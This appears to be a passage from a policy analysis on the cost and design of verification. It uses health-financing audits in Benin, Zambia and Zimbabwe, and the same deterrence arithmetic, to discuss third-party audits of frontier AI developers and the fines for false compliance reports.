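The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some are based on total spending and others on bonuses. Benin's figure would fall to about 33% if calculated as a share of bonuses and checking costs combined. Records of checking costs are also poor. *Verification in results-based financing for health*, a comparison of World Bank projects by Vergeer, Heard and colleagues, found little documentation and used staff effort as a stand-in for cost.

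*Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (Antony, Bertone and Barthes, 2017) reports that Benin's scheme paid clinics and hospitals $1,936,075 in bonuses in one year and spent $958,484 checking their claims, or about 50 cents per dollar of bonuses. All three researchers had worked on the scheme. Grover and colleagues give a lower figure of about 30 cents, which matches the cost of the home visits to patients alone.

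Even the higher figure leaves out staff time. The scheme's field staff spent 67% of their hours on checks, so they had less time to help clinics improve. Bonuses arrived up to eight months after the end of the quarter in which clinics earned them, which weakened the incentive.

The scheme got little in return for this. In the first round of home visits, 12% to 47% of the patients on the clinics' records could not be found. Nobody analysed the results systematically, and officials generally preferred to talk to clinics that over-reported rather than fine them. Antony and colleagues argue that this made the checks "practically irrelevant". Benin later suspended the home visits while it designed a cheaper method.

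A separate Belgian-funded scheme in Benin had health workers review each other's results. *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin* gives its yearly cost as about €107,000 for these reviews and €29,000 for checks by groups of patients. That is 8 euro cents per person in the five districts, compared with about 40 US cents in the other scheme. The difference would be smaller if the Belgian figure included technical assistance. Peer reviewers may also be lenient with each other.

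### Checking by risk

A scheme can save money by visiting the clinics most likely to over-report. Zimbabwe began moving to this approach in 2014. *Results-based financing as a strategic purchasing intervention* reports that one of the country's two programmes eventually classed only 2% of clinics as high risk, and that the other ended outside checks by the University of Zimbabwe in late 2017 to save money. The paper reports no evidence of significant cheating, but a programme is less likely to detect cheating once it stops using outside checkers.

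Data from Zambia show how much targeting can help. Grover and colleagues compared reports with records at 140 clinics for each quarter of 2013. They counted a clinic as over-reporting if its claims would have earned a bonus at least 10% too high. Twenty-six clinics over-reported in the first quarter and 21 in the second, including 15 of the original 26.

Suppose an auditor could visit 28 clinics in the second quarter:

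| How the auditor chooses 28 clinics | Over-reporting clinics found, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 4 |
| 14 previous over-reporters, 14 others at random | 9 |
| All 26 previous over-reporters, 2 others at random | 15 |

Targeting also helps the checks pay for themselves. Grover and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a visit by multiplying the fine by the chance of finding over-reporting, then subtracting the result from the price of the visit. If a visit costs $500 and the fine is $1,000 (both invented figures), 28 visits cost $14,000. Random visits would bring in about $4,000 in fines, and fully targeted ones about $15,000.

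An auditor who visited only previous offenders would have missed 18 of the 32 clinics that over-reported in the third quarter, because those 18 had not done so in the second. Clinics with clean records would soon learn that nobody was checking them. The auditor also needs to know who the previous offenders are. In Zambia, researchers had checked all 140 clinics, but an auditor who had visited only 28 would know about only some of the offenders.

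Grover and colleagues found that machine learning, particularly a method that combines many decision trees, did better than the sampling methods they tested. But such a model has to be trained on earlier checks, and it can go out of date as clinics change their behaviour. A scheme therefore still needs some random visits to find new offenders and to estimate how common over-reporting is.

### When does false reporting pay?

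An organisation that cares only about money gains from a false report if:

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a false report is worth $2 million and the chance of being caught is 20%. To make honesty the better choice, the penalty must exceed $2 million ÷ 0.20, or $10 million. If the organisation also has to give back the $2 million when it is caught, the penalty need only exceed $8 million. For organisations that keep the gain, the required penalty changes with the chance of being caught:

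| Chance of being caught and punished | Penalty needed to deter a $2 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million |
| 20% | $10 million |
| 50% | $4 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million |

The chance in the first column is the product of several chances. If an auditor examines the relevant case 80% of the time, recognises half of the violations, and the authorities punish half of those, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. In Benin the authorities punished almost none of the violations that auditors recognised, so spending more on visits would have deterred almost nobody.

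Burundi's fines show how easily a penalty can be too small. If an outside check found a discrepancy of 10–20%, the scheme was supposed to withhold 10% of the clinic's bonus. A clinic that inflated a $1,000 bonus by 15% would gain $150 and risk losing $115. Unless it also had to repay the excess, it would gain $35 even if it was caught every time.

The fines in American state AI laws look small by the same test. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which can't deter a $2 million gain even if detection is certain. With a 20% chance of detection, it deters only gains below $200,000. At the same odds, New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations deters gains below $600,000. The EU's maximum, by contrast, is 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, enough to deter gains below €60 million.

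These figures could understate how much the laws deter, because a developer may fear losing customers, investors or staff more than a fine, and several violations could bring several fines. But regulators rarely know what a false report is worth to a company. Releasing a model a month before a competitor could be worth far more than $2 million, while skipping a test on a minor update might save only a few days' work.

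The formula also holds only if the false report is deliberate. Fines don't prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making, and many of the errors in vaccination data came from outdated population figures and careless tallies. Very large penalties can also encourage concealment, as fear of punishment did among Pakistan's polio vaccinators. Raising the chance of detection costs more than raising the fine, but it also helps find honest mistakes.

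### When a larger sample stops helping

Each additional interview in a survey adds less precision than the one before. For a survey of routine vaccination where about 90% of children are covered, Cutts and colleagues calculate that 210 interviews give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, 645 give 5 points and 1,554 give 3 points. Narrowing the margin from 10 points to 5 takes 435 more interviews, and narrowing it from 5 to 3 takes another 909. Interviewers must visit about five households to find each eligible child, so the largest sample requires visits to about 7,770 homes.

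A larger sample does nothing about bias. Suppose the household list leaves out new settlements where few children are vaccinated, so that the survey overstates coverage by 6 points. The typical total error combines the bias with the error from chance:

typical error = √(bias² + (margin ÷ 1.96)²)

| Interviews | Margin from chance | Typical error with a 6-point bias | Typical error with a 3-point bias |
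|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | ±10 points | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 645 | ±5 points | 6.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,554 | ±3 points | 6.2 points | 3.4 points |

With the incomplete list, increasing the number of interviews from 645 to 1,554 barely improves accuracy. Halving the bias by adding the missing settlements helps much more. A survey of 210 children from the more complete list would be slightly more accurate than one of 1,554 from the incomplete list.

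If the doubt is whether the records are true, the money is better spent on back-checks. *A results to action framework for community verification* covers a programme in Zimbabwe that provided circumcisions to reduce the spread of HIV. Of 36,877 records selected for a check at the clinics, 94% were sufficiently complete. But of 3,676 patients selected for a home check, interviewers spoke to only 55%. Some of the others had probably moved or given the wrong address, so this doesn't show that the clinics invented them. A more determined search for 100 of the missing patients might have settled whether they were real, which checking another 30,000 records at the clinics would not have done.

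Sometimes a survey isn't worth paying for. Cutts and colleagues point out that clinics usually overstate vaccination coverage, so a low reported figure probably means coverage really is low, unless many clinics failed to report or the target population was greatly overestimated. Finding out why families aren't getting vaccinated is then more useful than measuring the shortfall precisely. They also think the money for a household survey would often be better spent on improving clinics' record-keeping, which would also make later surveys more accurate.

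Sampling more records stops helping sooner in an audit of an AI developer, which may have only 40 releases. Once the auditor has checked the records for all of them, sampling error is zero. Any further money should go towards looking for models missing from the list of releases, or re-running tests whose records may be false.

### What an AI audit might cost

Published prices for auditing a leading AI developer are scarce. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists the types of cost but gives no dollar figures. Reviewers usually charge for their time, so fees rise if the relevant records are scattered across many teams. The developer's managers also have to negotiate the terms, its employees have to give interviews, and its lawyers may need to supervise what the reviewers see.

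If an audit takes ten specialists six months, and each costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the fee would be about $2.5 million. If the developer's staff spend as much time on the audit at the same rate, the total would be about $5 million. This is a rough estimate based on assumed figures, and an audit with continuous access to every system would cost much more.

Delay could cost more than the audit itself. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a week, again an invented figure, a two-week delay would postpone $20 million in revenue, and the developer might lose some of it to competitors. The length of the delay depends on the type of audit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests a review every 12 months in its two more demanding options. Annual reviews need not delay releases unless the reviewer finds a serious failure. An auditor could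 also confirm before a release that the required test records exist and re-run a sample of the tests afterwards, though that may be too late for the most dangerous capabilities.

Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. The same paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about a dozen a year. The count doesn't show how many of these auditors caused, or how many outsiders had access without causing harm. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers and recording which files each one opens. Reviewers may also find weaknesses that a thief could have used. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security for this reason.

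#### Too few auditors

For now, developers may find it harder to find a good auditor than to pay for one. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely. Its members are the companies that would be audited, so they could benefit from emphasising the shortage. But Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow rapidly.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. If each audit needs ten specialists, the six companies in the White House accord would need 60 at about the same time, plus others for back-checks. People with these skills can also work for the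 developers, probably for more money.

Combining different kinds of firm could make the supply of auditors go further. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist in testing AI models. The accountants could check dates, approvals and lists, leaving the specialists to judge the tests. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate their procedures where possible.

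Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would save time because the evaluators would not have to relearn a company's systems for each audit, but the saving isn't worthwhile if they lose their independence. Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office and a social life with employees would find it harder to criticise them.

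### Should smaller developers get lighter checks?

Part of an audit's cost is the same for companies of any size. The $5 million in the example above would be 1% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, but 25% for one with $20 million. Compulsory full audits could therefore drive small developers out of business and leave the market to the largest ones. They would also occupy scarce auditors who could be examining more dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of audit for advanced AI in general and the second level for the companies closest to the state of the art.

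The main objection to lighter checks for smaller companies is that a company's size is a poor measure of the harm its models could do. A small company could build a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying a larger company's published weights, and it may have fewer staff working on safety. If it publishes the weights of its own model, it can't recall them after someone finds a problem. Lighter checks therefore make more sense for less capable models than for smaller companies. But if developers measure capability with their own tests, eligibility for lighter checks would depend on another self-report, so an outsider would have to repeat at least a few of those tests.

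Heavy fines can't fully make up for auditing only a few small developers at random. With a 10% chance of an audit, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain to deter a violation, even if the auditor never misses one. A developer with $20 million in revenue may be unable to pay $20 million for a violation that earned it $2 million, and its owners may let it go bankrupt. For small developers, a cheap check every year, such as comparing the list of releases with dated test records, would probably deter more violations than a rare but thorough audit. Public money or fees from larger developers could cover the cost, and the auditor could investigate further wherever a record was missing.
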